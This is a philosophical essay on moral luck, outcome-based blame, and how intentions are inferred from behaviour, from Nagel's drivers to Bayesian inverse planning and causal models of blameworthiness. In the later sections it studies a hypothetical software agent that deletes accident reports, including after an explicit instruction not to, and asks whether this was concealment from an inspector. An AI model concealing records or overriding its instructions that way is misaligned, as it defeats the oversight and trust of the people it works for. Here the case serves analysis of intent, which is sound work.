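If Ruth tries to hide the accident reports, an outcome-based account holds her responsible only if she succeeds, and that may depend on a backup she doesn't know about. This seems like a good reason to reject the account, at least for blame. But most people blame a careless driver who kills someone more than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, so rejecting the account means giving up the common habit of blaming people more when the outcome is worse.

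### Choosing by the expected result

Nobody can base a decision on its actual outcome, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, describes Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor but troublesome skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't find out which.

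In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) states objective consequentialism as the view that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences. By this standard, Jill acts rightly only if she prescribes the drug that is in fact the cure. She knows that drug A is not the right choice, since one of B and C would do better. Yet she plainly ought to prescribe A. Suppose that relief is worth 80, a cure 100 and death −10,000. Drug A has an expected value of 80, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950.

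Objective consequentialists usually reply that an act's actual consequences make it right, but that people should base their decisions on the expected ones. Jackson instead builds expected value into the theory of what people ought to do. He uses it to explain why people may favour their friends and family. They can predict more reliably what will help people they know well.

Either way, Jill should choose by expected results. Most outcome-based theories agree, but they differ on whose probabilities to use. If Jill has not read the research and wrongly feels sure that B is harmless, B has the highest expected value by her own estimate. Calling her choice right on that basis would reward her for not reading. A theory can avoid this by using the probabilities a reasonable doctor would have reached, but it then depends on what was foreseeable. In *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*,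 Andrić and Tanyi (2015) argue that the main problems of both objective and subjective consequentialism remain even if risk becomes a separate moral consideration, as Martin Peterson proposes.

Jill can use expected value to decide what to prescribe, but this does not settle how we should judge her afterwards. Suppose she gambles on B. The expected value of that choice is −4,950 whether the patient recovers or dies. If we judge her only by that figure, she deserves the same blame in both cases, and her responsibility no longer depends on the actual outcome. A defender of the outcome-based account who wants the death to count against her must therefore explain how luck can make her more blameworthy.

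### Two drivers with the same fault

Philosophers call luck in how an act turns out resultant luck. The best-known examples come from Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979). In one, two drivers have both neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one driver, who can't stop in time and kills the child. Nobody runs in front of the other. Nagel says that the driver who kills the child will blame himself for the death, whereas the other has only a slight negligence to blame himself for.

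A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, but he will have nothing to reproach himself for. Luck therefore seems to increase blame for a fault without creating blame where there was no fault. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt we seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be exactly right, since a drunk driver who hits nobody would then deserve no blame, but it does explain why a faultless driver deserves none however bad the accident is.

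Nagel denies that the harsher judgement is only a passing reaction to a disaster. Someone who has left a baby in the bath with the tap running already knows, as she rushes upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not.

The two drivers show that three claims, each of them plausible, cannot all be true.

1. People are morally assessable only for what is within their control. This is the control principle.
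2. If two people differ only in ways that neither controls, they deserve equal blame.
3. The driver who kills the child deserves more blame than the driver who gets home.

The control principle holds that people are to blame only for what they control. Neither driver controls whether a child runs into the road, so if the drivers differ only in that respect, the principle implies that they are equally to blame. Anyone who holds that the driver who hits a child is more to blame has to reject or weaken the principle.

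That principle is hard to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of a wowho steps on your toes. You stop blaming her if you learn somebody pushed her. Nagel thought the principle was more than a generalisation from easy cases like this one, because each time we notice another way in which someone lacked control, we feel less entitled to blame them. Like Adam Smith before him, he also thought people accept the principle in the abstract but go against it in particular cases.

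Rudy Hiller (2016), in *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility*, replies that the paradox arises only because Nagel assumes that responsibility requires total control, and proposes that a fair opportunity is enough. On such a view, the driver with the bad brakes can be responsible for the death because he could easily have taken the car to a garage. But the other driver missed the same opportunity, so we still need a reason to blame one more than the other.

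### The lorry driver's regret

In one of Williams's examples, a lorry driver runs over a child who has darted into the road, though he was driving carefully and is not at fault. Williams expects him to feel what he calls agent-regret. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes this as distress at bad consequences for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. Bystanders can wish that the child had lived, but only the driver can wish that he had not killed the child. He may also want to make amends in a way that nobody would expect of a bystander. Williams adds that people will rightly try to console the driver, but would have doubts about him if he accepted the consolation too readily.

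Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, attributes these doubts to the limits of what the driver can know. He can't be certain he was careful, and he has an interest in believing that he was. A conscientious person in his position will suspect that he missed something. When friends reassure him, they add their judgement to his. Suppose he becomes sure he did nothing wrong but still feels awful because the child died under his wheels. His friends will sympathise, but if he starts to blame himself, they will correct him again. Rosebury concludes that the remaining unhappiness is not a moral feeling.

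Susan Wolf gives it more importance. She describes a virtue, similar to generosity, that she says has no name. It consists in taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice requires. A driver who shrugged off the death would lack this virtue, and we would think less of him for that, even though he was no more to blame than a driver who grieved.

Michael Moore objects that if people should blame themselves more when they cause more harm, we have no good reason to deny that they are more blameworthy. His objection applies to the driver with the bad brakes, who already has a fault to blame himself for, but not to the lorry driver, who has none. Nagel says that the faultless driver is not yet a case of bad moral luck. Agent-regret shows that an outcome can change what someone feels and perhaps what he ought to do for the victims, but it isn't evidence that luck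 changes blame.

### Equal blame for equal fault

One way to resolve the conflict is to deny that the driver who kills deserves more blame. David Enoch and Andrei Marmor do this in *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), and Rosebury defends the same position at length. He thinks we should judge an act by what the agent knew, and could reasonably have found out, when she acted. Good intentions are not enough, because people also have a duty to find out what their actions may do, and that duty becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

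Rosebury applies this to the baby in the bath. The carer is equally negligent whether or not the baby drowns. If it drowns, her horror at the death and her self-reproach make each other worse. If it survives, she has as much reason to reproach herself, but no disaster to relive. We mistake the stronger emotion for a harsher judgement. Rosebury points out that even the memory of a near miss can bring on a cold sweat, which would be odd if the carer thought she had "merely" been careless.

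Enoch later compared blame with judgements of rationality. A basketball coach must choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the odds she knew, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that we care about such assessments because they predict her future decisions better than a single result does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people often do predict from past results, rationally or not, but finds the comparison with rationality promising even without Enoch's claim about prediction.

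Matt Talbert supports the same conclusion with two shooting cases. In one, two assassins shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit him. Theories of causation disagree about which pair of assassins contributed more to the death. If causal contribution affected blame, we would have to decide which theory is correct before we could say how much blame each assassin deserved, which Talbert finds implausible. He concludes that causal contribution does not affect the degree of blame, and that the outcome therefore does not affect it either.

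Joel Feinberg raised a difficulty for anyone who tries to keep luck from affecting blame by judging only what happens in the mind. A coughing fit can interrupt a gunman's decision to shoot, just as a bird can get in the way of his bullet. If we must ignore the bird because he didn't control it, it seems we must ignore the cough too, and then a person who never finished deciding to shoot may deserve as much blame as one who fired.

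### Responsible for more, but no more to blame

Michael Zimmerman accepts this consequence. He distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility, meaning what she is responsible for, from its degree, meaning how much praise or blame she deserves. Hartman's *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* illustrates the distinction with two drunk drivers. Killer hits a kerb on his way home and kills a pedestrian standing on it. Merely Reckless does exactly the same when nobody is there. For Zimmerman, only Killer is responsible for a death, but the two deserve equal blame.

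In the same way, if the backup fails, Ruth is responsible for the inspector having nothing to read. If it works, she is responsible only for trying to bring that about, but she is equally blameworthy. The outcome-based account therefore helps determine what people must answer for, while the amount of blame depends on fault.

People who blame Killer more will say that a death adds something serious to what she is responsible for, and that it should affect how much blame she deserves. Zimmerman's answer depends on the control principle, which they doubt. His position is consistent, but his distinction gives them no new reason to accept it.

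He also extends it much further than resultant luck. Hartman adds three characters to show how far.

- No Start gets into her car drunk, but the engine fails and she takes a cab.
- Works Tonight would have gone to the party and driven home drunk, but her employer called her in to work.
- Scarred Childhood lost her father to a drunk driver and never drives drunk. Without that loss she would have behaved like the others.

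On Zimmerman's view, all of them are as blameworthy as Killer. Works Tonight has done nothing wrong, so there is nothing she is responsible for, but she deserves blame because of what she would freely have done. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits that would help her resist a tyranny. She would have collaborated with the Nazis if she had lived under them. Hanna thinks she is clearly less culpable than someone who did collaborate. Other critics doubt that there are facts about what people would freely have done in lives so different from their own.

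Someone could accept Zimmerman's distinction for Killer and Merely Reckless and still refuse to blame Works Tonight, but they would have to explain why luck in circumstances affects blame when luck in results does not.

### If luck really does change blame

Hartman argues that fairness can't provide that explanation. If it is unfair for Killer to deserve more blame than Merely Reckless because of a pedestrian neither of them controlled, it is equally unfair for Merely Reckless to deserve more than Works Tonight because of a phone call from an employer, or more than Scarred Childhood because of how the two grew up. If responsibility required removing all such unfairness, people would have to create their own characters from nothing. That is impossible, so nobody would be responsible for anything. Anyone who wants to keep responsibility therefore has to accept some unfairness of this kind,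 and can't reject resultant luck just for being unfair.

In that argument, Hartman shows only that people who accept other kinds of moral luck can't appeal to fairness to deny that Killer is more blameworthy. He doesn't show that Killer is in fact more blameworthy. Talbert's argument doesn't rely on fairness, so Hartman's doesn't affect it.

Hartman went further in a 2017 book, with an example of three people who set out to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires but hits a passing bird, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman argues that luck makes Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target and, by analogy, Off-Target less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. Critics reply that Sneezy and Off-Target seem equally blameworthy, since both had fully decided to kill. Circumstances more plausibly affect blame when they influence whether someone ever forms the plan, as with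 the collaborators, but those cases are much less like Off-Target's.

Moore defends resultant luck more directly. He thinks people who cause harm really are more blameworthy, and that this best explains why we resent people who succeed in harming us more than people who fail, and why we feel guiltier when we cause harm. He also argues that the control principle confuses two meanings of luck, lack of control and freakishness. A gunman whose bullet flies straight to its target isn't lucky in the ordinary sense, although he didn't control whether a hurricane-force wind would blow it off course. In Moore's view, freakish events shouldn't affect blame, but the bullet's hitting its target wasn't freakish.

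This describes how people talk accurately, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The driver with the bad brakes may be on a street where a child runs out once in ten years. If he hits and kills a child there, the death is a fairly unlikely result of skipping one check, yet this is when people want to blame him more.

Michael Otsuka allows luck to affect blame only after someone has taken a risk that he could have declined. On this view, a careful driver who kills a dog is not blameworthy. A reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving properly, so he deserves more blame if he kills the dog than if the dog escapes. As evidence, Otsuka says that the owner of a dead dog can reasonably resent the driver more than the owner of a dog that escaped could. A follower of Zimmerman can reply that the death gives the owner something more to resent the driver for, and that stronger resentment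 is understandable but not justified.

### A fair bet and a lottery

Tony Honoré argued in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988) that we can fairly hold people responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when they are not at fault. He called this outcome responsibility and compared acting to placing a bet. He argued that people take credit when their actions turn out well, partly by luck, so they should also bear the loss when those actions turn out badly. For anyone with ordinary abilities, the credits should outweigh the debits over a lifetime, and everyone is subject to the same rules. Honoré also thought accepting the results of our actions as our own is part of being a person with a history and a character.

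Under this scheme, a person who is clumsy or slow to react will lose more often than others through no choice of his own. Honoré accepted that the scheme is unfair to people who can't succeed reasonably often, and restricted it to those who can. Even so, a capable driver who, at twenty, kills a child has suffered a loss that years of small successes will hardly balance, and he can't opt out of the scheme, since living means acting.

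The argument is more convincing as a case for liability than for blame. A warehouse company that saves money by deleting old files automatically can fairly be asked to pay when the system deletes something important, because it has kept the savings in every other month. This does not show that anyone at the company deserves more blame in the month the system goes wrong, and Honoré did not claim that outcome responsibility always brings blame.

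In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis describes Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and Dum misses, so Dee receives the maximum penalty, which Lewis takes to be death, and Dum a short prison sentence. They are equally wicked and dangerous, and the law can't deter success separately from attempts, since nobody who tries to kill makes a further choice about whether to succeed. Lewis therefore asks whether we could see the difference in their sentences as the result of a lottery that both must enter.

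He starts with an open lottery and changes it step by step.

1. A court sentences everyone who tries to kill to draw straws. A person who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means death.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret until the sentence.
3. The official announces the result at once.
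4. Those who draw long straws now serve a short prison sentence, so that people take the trial seriously.
5. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime. If the stand-in victim dies, so does the offender.
6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the offender has lost the lottery.

The sixth version is the present practice. Lewis finds no difference in justice between any step and the next, so he concludes that the practice is just if and only if the open lottery is. In favour of the lottery, equally guilty people face equal odds, and we usually accept a lottery as fair when a burden can't be divided. Against it, one of two equally guilty people dies and the other soon goes free. Lewis thinks the case for the lottery is stronger, but he still doubts that it is just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

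A remark in one of Lewis's footnotes suggests another problem. If the victim's chance of dying was exactly even, the court could execute the offender only when the victim survived, and the offender's risk of death would still match the victim's. But nobody who thinks murder should carry a heavier penalty than attempted murder would accept this version, because they want the penalty to be heavier *for the death*. Lewis may have found a defense of the practice, but it isn't why people support it.

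Rosebury defends heavier penalties for success without claiming that successful offenders deserve them. If murder carries a heavier penalty than an attempt, a would-be murderer has an incentive to fail, and a few may half-deliberately bungle the attempt. The state would have to monitor people intrusively to punish every careless act as if it had ended in disaster. These are policy reasons, and legislators can weigh them differently. The *Model Penal Code*, for example, prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

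### What a crash reveals about the driver

Norvin Richards explains differently why we blame people more when things go badly. He distinguishes what people deserve from how we are justified in treating them, given how little we know. We can rarely observe how careful a driver was, so we treat a crash as evidence of carelessness.

Suppose 20% of drivers are careless. A careless driver has a 1% chance of crashing in a given year, and a careful driver has a 0.1% chance. The table shows what we should expect among 10,000 drivers.

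| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| No crash | 1,980 | 7,992 | 9,972 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Before we know whether a driver has crashed, the probability that he is careless is 20%. Of the 28 who crash, 20 are careless, so learning of a crash raises the probability to 20/28, or about 71%. Learning that a driver has not crashed lowers it only to about 19.9%, so a year without a crash is very weak evidence that a driver is careful. It is therefore reasonable to become much more suspicious of a driver who has crashed, even if luck doesn't change what he deserves.

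Lewis objects to punishing people on evidence like this. He considers the suggestion that courts punish successful attempts more because success is a sign that the offender was wholehearted. He replies that if we learned that older offenders were on average more wholehearted, we still wouldn't think it just to lengthen sentences by age. He thinks courts should look at all the evidence about the particular attempt. In the table, someone who blamed every driver who crashed would wrongly blame 8 of the 28 and miss 1,980 careless drivers who didn't crash.

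The explanation also stops working once we know how careless each driver was. Suppose a full investigation shows that both of Nagel's drivers skipped the same brake check, for the same reason, and were otherwise equally careful. We then already know that the driver who killed the child was careless, and the crash can't make us more certain. If we still want to blame him more, we must either suspect carelessness that the investigation missed or believe that the death itself makes him more blameworthy. Richards's explanation supports only the suspicion, which Nagel rules out by stipulating that the two drivers were equally negligent.

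The same is true of Ruth. If she succeeds in keeping the reports from the inspector, we may suspect that she looked for backups first, which would suggest a more determined plan. But if her messages show that she checked for copies and believed there were none, we already know how determined she was, whether or not the backup worked.

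## Why behaviour does not settle what was intended

If Ruth wrote messages about her plan, an investigator can read them. But often he has only the deletion and its circumstances, and must infer the beliefs and goals that would have led to it. People make this kind of inference all the time. When a man leaves the office, stops, pats his pockets and goes back in, his colleagues assume he has left something on his desk, because someone who had would behave like that.

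Such reasoning relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the principle of rationality. We expect agents to choose the actions that best achieve what they want, given what they believe. We can use the principle to predict what Ruth will do if she wants to hide the reports, and we use it in reverse to work out what she wanted from what she did.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this reverse reasoning a mathematical form. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent has a certain goal, once we have seen it act, is proportional to the product of two others:

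P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the agent acted. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. To calculate the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assumed that every step takes the agent some effort until it reaches its goal, and that the agent usually, though not always, takes the route that requires the least effort.

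They then showed people a dot moving through a simple maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. The dot often had to get past a wall. If the wall was solid, a dot that went round it might equally well have been heading for A or B. If the wall had a gap that gave a short cut to B, people who saw the dot take the same route round the wall thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. So what we can infer from an action depends on the alternatives. If Ruth could have freed far more disk space by deleting a folder of old videos, the fact that she deleted the accident reports instead is evidence against the explanation that she needed the space.

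The table compares people's ratings with the best version of the model in each experiment, and with the rule of thumb that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| What people judged | People | Best version of the model | Its correlation | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the dot is heading now | 16 | Goals can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.96 |
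| Where it was heading earlier | 16 | Goals can change on the way | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Which path it will take next time | 23 | The dot may want to stop somewhere first | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The model matches people's judgments very closely, but in the first experiment the rule of thumb did almost as well. The model's advantage was large only in the third, where people had to work out a goal from several journeys and apply it to a new one. That experiment also needed a different set of possible goals from the first two. The correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, so a model that reproduced a shared mistake would score just as well.

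*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to goals that concern another agent, such as helping or hindering someone who is trying to open a box. Keeping an inspector from his reports is one such goal.

### Three explanations for a deleted folder

The same method applies to the software agent that deleted the folder after the manager typed "tidy the archive". Suppose there are only three possible explanations: the agent aimed to keep the reports from the inspector (concealment), it mistook the folder for something else (error), or it took "tidy" to mean removing everything old, whatever the manager wanted (over-literal obedience). The numbers in this example are invented.

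| Explanation | Prior | Chance of deletion if true | Product | Probability after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 10% |
| Error | 60% | 0.3 | 0.180 | 41% |
| Over-literal obedience | 35% | 0.6 | 0.210 | 48% |

The products add up to 0.435, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A program trying to conceal something would almost certainly have deleted the folder, but concealment is the least likely explanation because it was so improbable to begin with.

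Now the manager adds an instruction never to delete accident reports. Before the next inspection, the program deletes another folder of them. The chance of this deletion is still 0.9 if the program is concealing the reports and 0.3 if it is making an error. The chance falls to 0.05 if the program follows instructions to the letter, because such a program would have obeyed the new one. Multiplying the earlier products by these figures gives 0.0405, 0.054 and 0.0105. The probability is now 39% for concealment, 51% for error and 10% for over-literal obedience.

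This calculation assumes that, under each explanation, the first deletion makes the second no more or less likely. That assumption is doubtful if the explanation is error. If the program misread the first folder because of a fault that nobody has repaired, it will probably misread the second one too. If we raise the chance of a second error from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of concealment drops to 19% and the probability of error rises to 76%.

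The result also depends on the priors. Three observers who agree on every chance of deletion can still reach different verdicts:

| Priors: concealment, error, obedience | After one deletion | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 62%, 37% | 2%, 45%, 53% | 11%, 74%, 15% |
| 5%, 60%, 35% | 10%, 41%, 48% | 39%, 51%, 10% |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 35%, 29%, 35% | 75%, 21%, 4% |

After two deletions, the first observer thinks concealment is unlikely, and the third thinks it is three times as likely as not. An investigator judging Ruth can base his priors on long experience of clerks and their reasons for deleting things, but he has little to go on when judging a new kind of program. Someone who is certain that programs have no intentions gives concealment a prior of zero, and no number of deletions will raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Participants in the maze experiments did not face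 this uncertainty about whether an agent has intentions at all, because Baker and colleagues told them that the dots were intelligent aliens.

### When several goals fit everything the agent does

Any act could be explained by an unlimited number of goals. Baker and colleagues point out that we could explain even an erratic path by supposing that the agent wanted to visit each point on it in turn, so they give complicated goals a lower prior. A single detour past the market on a woman's walk home from work may not show that she meant to go there, but if she passes the market whether she starts from work or from the doctor's, she probably does intend to go there.

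Goals are also hard to separate from beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, and she calls even though Bob has been betting confidently. Perhaps she wants his money and believes she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and takes his confidence as a sign that he holds the unlikely hand. The two goals are opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with a suitable belief.

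*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent always acts in the best way for those goals. It represents the goals as a reward function, which gives a number to what the agent does or brings about, and describes every reward function that would make a given pattern of behaviour the best one. The function that gives everything zero always qualifies, because an agent that cares about nothing can't do better by acting differently. Observers can rule out many of the others by watching the agent in new surroundings, provided that it always acts in the best way for its goals.

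People don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann show what happens without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever turns its goals into actions, including its biases and blunders. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more watching would teach him nothing. Even then, *any* reward function fits the behaviour. To prove it, we need only pick a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goals are. All four of these combinations, for example, fit everything Ruth does:

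| What Ruth wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To hide the reports | She takes sensible means to her ends |
| To let the inspector read them | She always does what serves her ends worst |
| Nothing at all | She behaves like this whatever she wants |
| At each moment, to do exactly what she is doing | She takes whatever is most rewarding now |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last three, although they look absurd, are not complicated and so can't be rejected on that ground. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the planner and the reward function together.

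1. Anyone who has both can work out the behaviour by applying the planner to the rewards. So no combination that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The third and fourth combinations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. They are therefore about as simple as any combination can be.
3. A realistic account of Ruth must also specify which of her acts are mistakes and how serious they are. Her behaviour doesn't fix these details, so the account is probably longer.
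4. The second combination is the first with the goals and the planner both reversed. Two minus signs take up very little room, so a preference for simplicity can't tell us whether Ruth wanted the reports hidden or read.

The first, second and fourth steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". The third is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples from psychology.

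Yet people do judge one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely, and that they can't have learned all of these by observation. Such assumptions seem safe enough for Ruth. We have no experience of clerks who reliably do the opposite of what they want, and if we suspected Ruth of this, we would have to suspect ourselves too. The assumptions are less safe for a program, which may fail in ways that no clerk would. An observer who assumes that the program errs only at random, as a tired person might, will mistake a systematic fault for a goal.

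### Whether there is anything more to find

So far the doubt has been about how to discover an intention that the agent definitely has. But some philosophers think there may be no fact about which of two interpretations is correct when both fit all the possible evidence.

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that behaviour does not settle what a speaker means. He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers do and say. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit just as well, since wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one. He can't settle it by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because he would first have to translate "same", and he could do so in a way that suits either answer. Quine held that two translation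 manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still conflict, with nothing to make one right and the other wrong.

Donald Davidson applied similar reasoning to beliefs and desires. To interpret people, we have to work out what they mean, believe and want all at once, because we can't use their words as evidence of their beliefs until we know what the words mean. We can begin only by assuming that they are mostly right about the world and mostly reasonable, which philosophers call the principle of charity. This principle resembles the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann find indispensable, but Davidson did not regard it as a guess about human nature that might turn out false, because he thought we would have no reason to credit a creature with beliefs at all if we could not interpret it charitably.

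Davidson thought the indeterminacy that remained was harmless, and compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. That comparison works only if the rival interpretations agree on everything that matters. But whether to blame Ruth for concealment depends on whether we interpret her as hiding the reports or as making space. If both interpretations fit everything she would ever do or say, including what she would have done had the disk been empty, it would be hard to say what we were blaming her for. Real investigators almost never face such a case, though that of the sophisticated terror bomber, who needs his victims only to seem dead, may be closer to it.

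Dennett's view, set out in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), applies more directly to programs. We take the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to play against a chess computer is to suppose that it wants to win and ask what it would do next. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way *has* beliefs and desires, in the only sense in which anything does. If assuming that the software agent wants to hide accident reports predicts what it does across many situations, and no simpler description predicts it as well, then on this account the agent wants to hide them, and there is no further fact about what it wants.

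Many philosophers think Dennett's account counts too many things as having minds. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table written by its programmers. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but it seems to have no more intelligence than a jukebox. If so, whether a system has a mind depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Dennett's account also does little to settle blame. He said that a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs about the temperature of a room, but nobody thinks it deserves blame when the room is cold.

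### Asking the agent

Unlike the dot in the maze, Ruth can answer questions. Her answer may distinguish explanations that her behaviour doesn't, just as Alice could say whether she was hoping to win. But a denial is weak evidence, because both honest and dishonest people deny wrongdoing. Suppose the other evidence makes it 10% likely that Ruth meant to hide the reports, and that a guilty clerk would confess 20% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time, with each otherwise denying it. A denial then lowers the probability only to about 8%, while a confession raises it to about 53%.

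Even after the confession, Ruth is almost as likely to be innocent as guilty. She may have confessed to protect her manager or to end the interview. If an investigator presses harder, so that 50% of guilty clerks and 10% of innocent ones confess, he will get more confessions, but each will be weaker evidence of guilt. Ruth's confession would then raise the probability that she is guilty to only 36%.

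Sincere people can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference.

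Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation when the speaker doesn't know the true one. Nisbett and Wilson think people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. In another of their studies, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it made very similar predictions about the effect it would have had, so both groups seem to have relied on the same common-sense theory.

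Nisbett and Wilson accept that such reports are sometimes correct, when the real cause is also the obvious one. They also admit that they chose many of their situations because they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, are more optimistic and conclude that people often know how they chose between options that differ in several respects, such as rental homes. In five studies, people made such choices and then said how they had made them, and their reports were more accurate than the guesses of informed observers. However, Morris and colleagues judged accuracy by fitting mathematical models to the choices, so their measure of accuracy is itself an inference from behaviour.

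The stocking shoppers knew that they were trying to choose the best pair, but not why the pair they chose looked best to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that only the deciding is a proper object of introspection. If so, the stocking study gives little reason to doubt Ruth when she says what she was aiming at, though she may be mistaken about whether loyalty or fear moved her to aim at it.

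I think this defends self-knowledge well in simple cases but less well in cases with mixed motives. Suppose Ruth was short of disk space and also knew that the reports would embarrass her manager. She had two possible reasons to delete the folder, and may honestly remember doing it to free up space. But whether she would have deleted it for that reason alone is a question about causes, and she may know no more about those than the shoppers did.

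### What more evidence can settle

Observers who start with different priors can move closer to agreement as evidence accumulates. If the software agent deletes accident reports on six occasions, five of them after the clarified instruction, the observer who began with 1% for concealment reaches 92%, and the one who began with 20% goes above 99%. This works only because an error is less likely than concealment to produce each new deletion. If an unrepaired fault would produce the deletions just as reliably, no number of them would make concealment more probable relative to that fault.

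To separate those two, the investigator needs a situation in which they would lead to different acts, such as one where the inspector has already read the archive. He can arrange such a situation for a program, and formal tests of intention work this way. He cannot rerun Ruth's Friday, so he depends on whatever records survive. With the program, he may also be able to examine how it reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short algorithms for Alice. One calculates her odds from the cards and calls if she will probably win, and the other judges Bob's hand from his behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. Anyone who reads the algorithms can see at once what she wants, provided the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and checking that takes further interpretation.

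An observer cannot work out how rational an agent is from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if he has seen all the behaviour there could be. He has to assume how rational the agent is and defend that assumption on other grounds, such as what he knows of how people think or how engineers built the program. Evidence also cannot settle whether a harm that is inseparable from the agent's aim counts as intended, because that depends on a definition. And if Quine is right that some rival interpretations differ over no fact at all, evidence cannot decide between them.

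## Formal tests of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate whether an agent had a particular one. Most of their definitions use causal models, which consist of variables and rules for how their values depend on one another. A small model of Ruth's case has three variables: whether she deletes the folder, whether the backup works, and whether the inspector reads the reports. The rule for the last is that he reads them if she leaves the folder alone or the backup works. Nothing in the model determines whether the backup works, so the modeller assigns that a probability.

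The modeller finds out what would have happened in other circumstances by making an intervention, which means replacing one rule with a fixed value and leaving the rest alone. Suppose the modeller sets the inspector never to read the reports, whatever Ruth does. Deleting the folder then no longer affects what he reads, though it still frees disk space. If Ruth would now leave the folder alone, hiding the reports was probably her reason for deleting it. To work out what she would do, the modeller also needs the probabilities she gives to possible events and a utility function, which gives a number to how much she values each result.

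Causal models also help to define causes. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy would have thrown his rock and shattered it anyway. Suzy's throw still plainly caused the breakage. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl account for this by imagining that Suzy does not throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw either. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw counts as the cause.

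### Blame as a difference in probability

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, working with Max Kleiman-Weiner, first defined how blameworthy an agent is for a particular harm. The definition compares what the agent did with something else the agent could have done:

degree of blameworthiness = (probability of harm from the act − probability of harm from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

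If the alternative would not have made the harm less likely, the degree is zero. If the alternative had no extra cost for the agent, the degree depends only on the difference in the probability of harm. If there are several alternatives, the degree is the highest that any of them gives. The person making the assessment chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less an alternative's extra cost reduces the degree.

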